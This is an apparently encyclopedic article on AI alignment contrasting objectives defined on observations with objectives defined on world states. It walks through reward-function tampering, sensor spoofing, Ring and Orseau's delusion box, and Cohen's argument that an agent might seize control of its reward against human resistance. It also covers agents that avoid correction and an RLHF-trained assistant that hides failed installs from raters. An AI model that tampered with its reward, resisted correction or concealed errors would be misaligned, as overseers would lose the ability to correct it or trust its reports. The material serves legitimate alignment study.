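# Observation-Based and World-State-Based Objectives in AI Alignment

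## States, observations and the places where a goal can be defined

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its training or planning works to increase. People usually care about an objective because of something in the world, such as a patient's recovery or food on a table. The system's computer has no direct contact with these things and receives only signals, such as pixels, readings from a scale, or a button press by someone who has looked. An *observation-based objective* computes its score from these signals, including a human rater's impressions. The score of a *state-based objective* should track the condition of the world itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

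As long as the readings are accurate, a goal defined on observations and one defined on world states rank actions the same way, so a designer can write down one while meaning the other. The two goals rank actions differently once the system can change the readings without changing what they measure. Much of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, deals with this difference in some form.

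### The formal setting

The standard model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observed Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction to its sensors.

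The *world state* s is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, including what nobody sees. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the world moves from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ with probability T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The agent then receives an *observation* oₜ with probability O(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ), where O is the *observation function*. The agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, written h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). A *policy* π is a rule that maps histories to actions. Different states can give the same observation, so histories do not identify states (*Belief Embedding Tree Search*, 2026), though they make some states more probable than others.

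Those probabilities form the agent's *belief state*, bₜ. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old one:

bₜ(s′) = O(oₜ | s′, aₜ) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) · bₜ₋₁(s) / P(oₜ | aₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state from the old belief after the action, the factor O weights each state by how likely the new observation is there, and the denominator rescales the total to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that is equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares tries to move east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability that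 it is on the easternmost square is 0.736. Provided T and O are correct, the agent needs to keep only this belief, because the rest of its history adds no information about where it is.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to take actions that bring a high total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces it. When nobody can write a good rule by hand, engineers often use a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would score an outcome.

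In the textbook process, the reward function R(s, a) takes the world state as an input, so on paper the classical theory already has a state-based objective. But the theory doesn't specify how anything reads s. In a real machine, some program has to compute the reward, and that program depends on sensors just as the agent does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent actually receives.

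An agent whose goal is defined over states can achieve it without knowing that it has, as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out. Even in a world that gives it no informative observations, the agent can choose the actions most likely to bring about a given state. Restating the goal in terms of observations removes this oddity but changes the goal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes a middle position, treating a reward that the agent never perceives directly but can estimate by an experiment, possibly a resource-intensive one.

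### A diamond and a camera

Suppose a system guards a diamond in a room, and a camera points at the diamond. The owner wants the diamond to be there at the end of the day. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to get a model to report what it has inferred about the world, uses a similar scene.

The system can guard the room, with a penalty of 0.10. The diamond then stays with probability 0.80, and the camera shows it if and only if it is there. Or the system can hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, with a penalty of 0.05. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.99, but the real one is unguarded and stays with probability 0.30.

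Let the score be 1 for a diamond and 0 for none, minus the cost. If the score depends on the picture, guarding is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and faking is worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, so the system fakes. If the score depends on the diamond, guarding is still worth 0.70, but faking is worth only 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the system guards. The system is equally competent and has the same beliefs about what each action does in both cases, so only the input to the score differs.

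The picture and the diamond are not the only candidates for that input. A score could depend on the whole history, which contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. A function of the history can give zero to any day on which the system hung up a photograph, if the designer thought of photographs. Or the score could depend on the belief state. An agent that has just covered the lens can work out that the picture would look the same with or without the diamond, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief where it was:

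(0.99 × 0.30) / (0.99 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.70) = 0.30

When the score depends on that belief, faking gets 0.25, the same as when the score depends on the diamond itself. The two scores match because, if an agent's model of the world is accurate, the belief it expects to hold about the diamond equals, on average, the actual probability that the diamond is there. But this requires an accurate model and a scoring function that reads the right entry in the belief, and both are hard to arrange for a system that learned its own model. As Everitt and colleagues note, the belief also cannot contain more information than the history it summarises.

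### Present function or predicted signal

Discussions of the subject often confuse the choice of input with a separate choice about how an agent scores the futures it imagines when planning. The agent can score each future with the scoring function it has now, or it can predict what score the scoring machinery will output when that future arrives. Everitt and colleagues write Θₜ for the settings of the reward program at time t. An agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps in the first case, and the sum of R(sₜ; Θₜ) in the second.

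The sums differ only if the program can change, so the diamond example needs a third action: rewriting the scoring program so that it always outputs 1. This action always succeeds and carries a penalty of 0.05. The room is again left unguarded, but the camera remains accurate.

| Action | Diamond, present function | Diamond, predicted signal | Picture, present function | Picture, predicted signal |
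|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the room | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fake the picture | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.94** | 0.94 |
| Rewrite the program | 0.25 | **0.95** | 0.25 | **0.95** |

The "diamond, predicted signal" column is for a hypothetical program that could read the diamond's presence directly. Scoring with the present function removes the system's gain from rewriting the program but not its gain from faking. Scoring the diamond instead of the picture does the reverse. Guarding scores highest only when the designer makes both changes.

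Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the first of these changes with a box that issues rewards. An agent told to get high output from the box has a motive to hack it. If the agent instead uses the present box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, a plan to hack the box will normally score low. They credit the idea to Daniel Dewey, who called such a system an *observation-utility agent*. The name can be confusing because it covers both the choice to score predicted *histories* and the choice to score them with the agent's *present* utility function. Demski and Garrabrant stress the present function, whereas Everitt and colleagues use Dewey's term simply for optimising a reward function that takes histories as input. An observation-utility agent in the diamond room has no reason to rewrite its program, but it may still hang up the photograph if its utility function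 does not give a lower score to histories in which it does so.

Both descriptions are idealisations, and many trained systems fit neither well. In an actor-critic design, one component chooses actions while another, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow. *Reward Function Design* points out that in such a system the learned critic, not the reward function, generally scores complex plans. Whether the critic's estimate tracks the diamond, the picture or the program's output depends on what it learned from the training data.

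### The problem of environmental goals

Training data may not determine whether a system learns a goal about the world or about its observations. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) consider how to train a system to put food in a room. One could place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, feed both readings to the system, and have people label the readings from food as good. Alternatively, a person in the room could press a button whenever there is food, and the system would receive a reward for each press. The system might then find a way to make a fake sandwich that weighs the right amount and looks real from where the camera and the person are. The training data fit "food in the room" and "sensors and a person that report food" equally well, so they don't rule out the fake.

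The same thing happens with the diamond. Suppose the owner labels a thousand recordings, all made while the camera was accurate. One hypothesis is that the label is 1 when the diamond is there, and another is that the label is 1 when the picture shows a diamond. Both predict every label perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the ratio of their probabilities is the same after the thousand recordings as before. A million more such recordings would not change it. Which goal the system ends up with therefore depends on its starting assumptions or on what the training method favours.

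The owner can rule out the hypothesis about the picture by emptying the room, hanging up the photograph and labeling the recordings 0. Other hypotheses would still fit, such as "the label is 1 when the owner *believes* the diamond is there", because the owner knew that these recordings were staged. To rule that one out, someone would have to supply correct labels for cases in which the owner was fooled.

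A rival hypothesis, that the reward itself is the goal, is even harder to rule out. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward. The paper shows that no observation can refute this conclusion, because it is consistent with whatever reward arrives.

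Better sensors can make faking less rewarding. In the diamond room, when the score depends on the picture, guarding the diamond scores higher than faking the picture if the fake works less than 75% of the time or carries a penalty of more than 0.29. Extra cameras and locks could meet either condition, but a more capable system can make faking the better option again. Taylor and colleagues therefore think that ever more elaborate sensors are unlikely to be enough for highly capable systems. They would prefer a system whose learned goal gives a low score to fooling all the sensors at once, even when the system can find a way to do it.

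A real sandwich and a printed photograph of one may look the same to a camera now, but later observations can differ, for example if the camera moves and reveals the paper. A model trained to predict future observations can therefore predict better by representing the two situations differently, which would at least give a state-based goal something to refer to. This advantage disappears if the system can replace all of its own inputs with a simulation, as in Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", because later observations then need never differ.

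### Tampering, spoofing and non-identifiability

*Reward-function tampering* changes the program that turns observations into a score, or the feedback that trains that program. In the diamond room, the system does this when it rewrites the program, and would also do it by intercepting the owner's corrections.

*Input tampering* changes how the observations relate to the features of the world that matter, without changing the program, so that the score rests on false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The equivalent in the diamond room would be splicing an old recording into the camera's cable.

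The photograph in front of the lens is a case of *spoofing*, a form of input tampering that stages a scene for the sensor but leaves the sensor intact. The camera still transmits whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the observation and the full state is unchanged. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task. Innocent acts can change this relation too, as when a robot turns its head and alters what its camera shows of the room, so their definition counts a change as tampering only when it takes the relation outside an intended range. Somebody has to choose that range, so a description of the physics alone cannot determine whether a given act was tampering.

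A system's incentive to interfere with a sensor, such as by covering a camera lens, depends partly on whether it uses that sensor itself. A system that uses the camera to navigate the room would lose its own view by covering the lens. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears if the reward program has a separate camera.

*Non-identifiability* is a fault in the evidence about the goal. Data of a given kind are adequate if an unlimited amount of them would single out the intended goal, or at least the behaviour it requires. The thousand recordings fail that test even though nobody has touched the camera and every label is true. The ambiguity is harmless while the system can only guard the diamond, because the goal about the diamond and the goal about the picture then require the same behaviour. But a system that learned the goal about the picture could guard the diamond for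 years and then hang up a photograph once it had one. Spoofing can also happen without any ambiguity. A designer who writes "maximise the probability that the picture shows a diamond" has specified the goal exactly, and the system will still fake the picture. Adding staged fakes with correct labels to the data would help when the goal is ambiguous, but not when the designer has specified the wrong one. The designer then has to change the objective or make the photograph harder to use.

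A system can also disappoint its owner without any of these failures. Suppose it seals the diamond in a block of concrete behind a small window. The camera feed is accurate, the designer's program is unchanged, and the diamond is in the room, so an objective that depends only on whether the diamond is there is fully satisfied.

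## Goals defined on the reward signal

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives its objective as a number among its observations. Theorists have worked out what an extremely capable agent would do with such a goal. Much of this work starts from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

### AIXI and the delusion box

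AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis about its environment. After a history h, it keeps the programs that reproduce every observation and reward in h when they receive the same actions. A program of length n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. If ξ stands for the probabilities that follow from these weights, the value of taking action a after history h is

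V(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · [r + max V(h′, a′)]

The sum runs over every observation o and reward r that could come next, h′ is the history with o and r added, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The calculation stops at a fixed horizon. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, although no real computer could compute which action that is.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as apparently the first complete theory of an optimal agent in an unknown computable environment. But AIXI assigns higher prior probability to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the chosen programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two choices of language that make AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct such a bias later.

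The formula refers to the world only through o and r. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when the agent can alter both. It defines a *delusion box* as any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Each action then consists of an ordinary action on the world and a small program d, which the box runs to turn each observation o into d(o). Initially, d changes nothing, but a reinforcement learner can choose a d that replaces every reward with 1, the maximum.

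The agent may not be sure that it has such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r̄, which is below 1, be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Then

value of using the box ≥ P · 1 = P

value of not using it ≤ P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

These bounds favor abstaining, because they give the agent no reward for trying a box that doesn't exist and full reward for abstaining in every world without one. Trying the box still has the higher expected reward when P > 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches when P passes two thirds, and if it brings 0.9, when P passes about 0.91. An agent that is already doing well needs to be more confident that the box exists, but because r̄ is below 1, some level of confidence short of certainty is always enough.

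The inequality does not establish that P ever gets that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough. The 2015 result on priors makes this a substantive assumption, because an AIXI with an unlucky prior might never find the box. Hibbard remarks that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves label most of them "statements" and "arguments". He also points out that the inequality does not depend on anything specific to AIXI. It applies to any agent that maximises a reward it can overwrite and is confident enough that it can do so.

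Ring and Orseau also gave the box to agents with other goals. Their goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves the value. If the box could display the right observations in three steps and getting them without the box would take ten, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, programs the box to show it something predictable.

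The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment, and it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau expect it not to use the box consistently, and conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems a broad conclusion to draw from a result about one unusual utility function. Hibbard wants a remedy that would work for the many purposes people might have, most of which are not the pursuit of knowledge.

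The reinforcement learner only has to overwrite its reward, so it can keep observing the world while it uses the box, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to block their own view of the world. Ring and Orseau then let the environment modify the agent's code. In the simplified case they analyse, the code can only be replaced by a simple program that sets the box's output to zero. The reinforcement learner already gets maximum reward for as long as its own code survives, so its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

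### Two causal routes to a higher reward

AIXI receives its reward already computed, so the delusion box doesn't distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues separate the two using *causal influence diagrams*.

Such a diagram is a set of nodes connected by arrows, with no loops. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. So however capable the agent is, influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path makes the goal possible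 but not certain, because an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing it.

Let A₁ be an action, S₂ the next world state, O₂ the observation that the reward program receives and R₂ the reward. As before, Θ₂ stands for the settings of the reward program. A further variable, Θᴼ₂, describes how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. Three paths then lead from the action to the reward:

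| Path | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ | Changes the world, as the designer hopes |
| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Tampers with the reward function |
| A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ | Tampers with the reward function's input |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two unwanted paths with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. In the version for reward-function tampering, the reward at each step is

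R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and two squares of the grid act as switches that flip a setting when the agent stands on them. A third square represents the user, and visiting it restores the intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values are reversed at the start, so the agent earns reward for rocks. A standard reinforcement learner flips the switches until both settings are +1 and then collects both diamonds and rocks. One diamond and one rock in the goal area then give a reward of 2 per step, whereas the intended reward function would give 0.

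In the version for input tampering, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest picture of the goal area. A special square adds a fake diamond to the picture, and the fake follows the agent as it moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

### Scoring plans with the present function

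Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, while designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge its imagined futures with its current reward function, as Dewey's observation-utility agent does.

In the first grid, the initial settings mistakenly give +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can push a single rock into the goal area, or it can tamper with the reward by flipping the diamond switch and then bring in a rock and a diamond. An agent that predicts its future reward signal expects 1 per step without tampering and 2 with it, so it tampers. An agent that applies its present reward function also predicts that the switch will flip, but it scores the result as 1 − 1 = 0. It still scores the single-rock plan as 1, so it chooses that plan. In the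 diagram for this second agent, future rewards depend on the settings Θ₁, which the designer fixed before the agent's first action, and the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ disappears.

This change does not help on the second grid, just as it did not remove the incentive to hang the photograph in the diamond room. Suppose the function correctly gives +1 per diamond, and the agent can either bring in one real diamond or make two fake ones appear in its picture of the goal area. Bringing in the real diamond scores 1 and faking scores 2, whether the agent uses its present function or a future one. The path through Θᴼ₂ does not pass through Θ₂, so removing the arrow out of Θ₂ leaves that path open. Ring and Orseau similarly note in a footnote that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box.

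Scoring with the present function also causes a problem that Everitt and colleagues call *time inconsistency*. If the user corrects the settings halfway through, an agent that has been pushing rocks in starts pushing them out again. An agent can handle this problem in two ways.

A "TI-considering" agent takes the coming change to its reward function into account. It foresees that after a correction its later actions will serve a different function and score badly under its present one. This adds a path to the diagram, from A₁ through Θ₂ to the next action A₂, and then through the state S₃ to the reward. The agent therefore has a motive to keep its reward function as it is. On the first grid, it leaves the switches alone, avoids the user and gathers rocks. It has no incentive to hack its reward, but it also avoids correction when its reward function is wrong.

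The agent can also ignore the change. A "TI-ignoring" agent picks each action as if it would control all later actions and keep using its current reward function. This false assumption makes the agent safe to correct. In its planning, changing the settings does not affect the reward, so it has no motive to protect or alter them. On the first grid, the user stands in the agent's way and the agent has no reason to make a detour, so it walks over the user's square, gets the right settings and gathers diamonds. This result depends partly on where the user is standing, because the agent has no motive to seek correction either.

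The better design depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental damage to the function or about being unable to change it. The choice of training algorithm may determine which design is used without anyone noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available later actions, tends to ignore future changes to the function. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, tend to consider them.

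All this depends on assumptions about the missing arrows. The reward function must be private, meaning that its settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, an agent might rewrite its function to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own future settings. For agents that consider future changes, the settings must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction. Another approach, reward learning that the agent cannot influence, lets an agent plan for corrections without resisting them.

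### A reward that reads the whole history

Any fix for input tampering has to rely on the information the reward function receives. Everitt and colleagues show that, in principle, the history is enough. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem.

The proof relies on the fact that a deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each history. A function that takes the whole history as input can therefore give reward as long as every action so far matches the policy, and stop after the first departure. On the second grid, the function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, one step to the right and then stops. Detouring to collect fake diamonds breaks this sequence, and the fakes earn no reward because the function no longer counts diamonds.

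To write a history-based reward function that rewards only the desired policy, the designer must already have that policy, and it would be simpler to run it directly. People use reinforcement learning because they can recognise a finished task more easily than they can spell out the steps. A useful reward function therefore has to accept many routes to the goal, including routes the designer never thought of, and one of those may involve tampering with the camera. A history-based function also stops penalising the agent once the agent has replaced it, so the designer would still need to combine it with one of the methods against reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues also discuss rewards computed from the agent's beliefs, which are easier to work with than long histories.

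### Agents that have to guess where reward comes from

An agent that scores plans with its current reward function needs a copy of that function to apply to imagined futures. Many reinforcement learners don't have a copy, so they receive rewards and have to work out what brings more. The 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is about very advanced agents of this kind.

Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, goes through the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, the true measure of how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. On the *distal* model of reward, what counts is the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera sees. Both fit all the agent's past data. Cohen then needs six assumptions:

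1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. Its starting assumptions don't favour the distal model so heavily that it never considers the proximal one.
4. Testing one model against the other is cheap.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some plan would give the agent lasting control over its reward, even against human resistance.
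6. An agent will probably beat much less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

Such an agent could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. After that, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering. Like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, it has an objective under which no level of safety is enough. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still a gain, and doing so would take energy away from other uses, such as growing food.

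Cohen acknowledges that the argument fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about the Earth and a computer that simulates chess games, so the program would have no reason to consider the second. A system that works in the wider world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third assumption, which a designer might be able to break, for example by staging fakes and pressing a button to mark them as invalid. Cohen answers that the proximal model then becomes "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is only slightly more complicated than before. He doesn't rule out that enough such complications would make the argument fail.

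A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner makes this objection in the post "Reward is not the optimization target". Training uses reward to select among agents, and a selected agent need not care about reward or know that it exists. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog ever learns of the contest. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that is repeatedly placed in new video games. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. This is a good answer for agents that keep receiving such evidence while they work, but a weaker one for systems that get no reward after training. Cohen expects those systems to be of limited use in some settings, but that doesn't show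 that they would seek reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models do.

People are another possible counterexample, because evolution selected them for reproductive success but few pursue it as a goal in itself. Cohen attributes this to evolution being slow and selecting only on lives that were actually lived. For instance, it has not had time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have never happened, so he expects it to eliminate such failures much faster.

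Cohen doubts that other AI systems could keep such an agent in check, because a guard that would itself seize control of its reward if it could has no reason to refuse an offer of maximal reward forever. But this argument presupposes that the guards satisfy the same assumptions as the agent, so it doesn't rule out guards of a different design.

The most constructive response is to build agents for which one of the argument's assumptions is false. An agent that counts only the next hour's reward has little time to regain the reward it loses by experimenting, and even less chance of taking control, though Cohen warns that it might find a way to stop the clock. He also proposes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and having it count only the rewards that arrive before the door opens. Someone would have to make sure that developers choose such designs. *Regulating advanced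 artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes mandatory reporting and production controls for AI systems that plan over long periods.

### AIXI without a reward signal

If a reward signal can lead to this behaviour, one could try to keep the ideal agent and drop the signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite the 2022 argument as a motive for doing so in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their version, AIXI maximises a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, which need not contain a reward.

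Not every such function makes sense as a goal. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/t for pressing a button for the first time at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

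Another difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing observations after a while, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the next observation therefore add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but it could also represent ignorance about what follows.

Whether the end of an interaction is read as death or as ignorance can change what the agent should do. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end is death, with zero reward afterward, always taking the safe action has value 1 and always taking the risky one has value 2/3. If the end is ignorance, the agent can assume the worst continuation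 that the possible rewards allow. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the agent assumes at least 1 per step even after the predictions run out, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, above that of the safe one. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they grant that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

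Their generalisation lets a designer replace the reward with any continuous function of what the agent does and observes, but the world state is still not an input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also had no reward signal, only a condition on its observations. In the example above, it turned to the delusion box when P passed 1/128, while the same kind of estimate for the reinforcement learner always gives a threshold of at least one half.

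## Goals defined on what human raters see

People can often tell which of two summaries is more useful, even if they could not write a reward function for usefulness. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns these judgements into a reward, and developers have used it to train assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The reward depends on a human rater's impression of what the system did, and the rater has often seen only part of it.

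### From comparisons to a reward

Training begins with comparisons. The system makes two attempts at a task, and a rater picks the better one. Let ξ stand for a *trajectory*, the full sequence of world states in one attempt, and let G(ξ) be its *return*, the total reward it deserves. The usual assumption is that raters tend to pick the attempt with the higher return but sometimes slip:

P(rater prefers ξ to ξ′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·[G(ξ) − G(ξ′)]))

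The number β measures how reliable the rater is. When β is 1, two attempts of equal value each win half the time, and an attempt that is better by 2 wins 88% of the time.

Engineers then train a reward model to predict these choices and use reinforcement learning to adjust the system until its attempts score highly under that model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the system directly to the comparisons.

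Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the goal if raters see the whole trajectory and choose by this formula. Each choice probability gives the difference between two returns, so together they determine the return function G up to an added constant, which doesn't change which behaviour is best.

Raters often see less than that. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case that Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported in 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. This is spoofing, as with the photograph in the diamond room, but the hand's controller did not need a model of cameras or raters, because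 trial and error reinforces whatever gets good ratings.

### What the reward model learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. In their model, the system sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only o = O(ξ), the part of the trajectory that reaches a screen or a log. From this the rater forms a belief B(ξ | o) about what happened, and judges the attempt by the average return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the judgement as if it were about the actual trajectory. With enough data, it therefore learns, up to a constant,

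G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ that could have happened. Two trajectories that look the same to the rater get the same score. This is true even if the reward model receives the full state as its input, so a goal can be observation-based although the program that computes it has access to the state.

The result assumes *deterministic observations*, which means the same state always produces the same observation, though different states may look alike. It allows the rater's belief to be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. If the rater were a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knew which policy had produced the attempt, the rater's errors would cancel on average and RLHF would pursue the true goal, for the same reason that a score based on an accurate belief worked in the diamond room. Real raters don't know the policy, which also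 changes during training.

Lang and colleagues write J(π) for the true average return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) for its average return as the rater sees it. They split the rater's mistakes into two kinds. The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is G_obs − G when the rater thinks too well of it, and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* is G − G_obs when the rater thinks too badly of it, and zero otherwise. Comparing a policy with a reference policy, they then define two failures:

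- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and it looks better to the rater (J_obs is higher).
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but it is actually worse (J is lower).

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can take time away from more useful work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work it was.

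The main theorem compares two policies. One is best by the true goal, J, but not by the rater's view, J_obs, and the other is best by J_obs but not by J. If observations are deterministic, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger or its underestimation error smaller. Larger overestimation error with higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and smaller underestimation error with lower J is called overjustification. The same problems arise with direct preference optimisation.

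### An assistant that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can log any errors as usual or add a command that discards them. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure.

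When only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failed attempt. The table gives the value of each action in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs half the time, and a rater who sees such a log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

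| Action after installing the drivers | True value, first situation | Value to the rater, first situation | True value, second situation | Value to the rater, second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first situation, the rater values a log that shows only the drivers at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The rater values a visible failure at −4, so the assistant gets a higher rating by hiding the failure. Ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to hide it, which is deceptive inflation.

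More suspicious raters would stop this, since with these numbers the assistant no longer benefits from hiding errors once the rater's suspicion passes 5/6. But suspicion causes the other failure in the second situation, where CUDA will probably not install and the assistant should leave it alone. To a suspicious rater, not trying to install it looks so much like a hidden failure that the assistant attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that it has nothing to hide. This overjustification lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5, so telling raters to be more sceptical is not a general solution.

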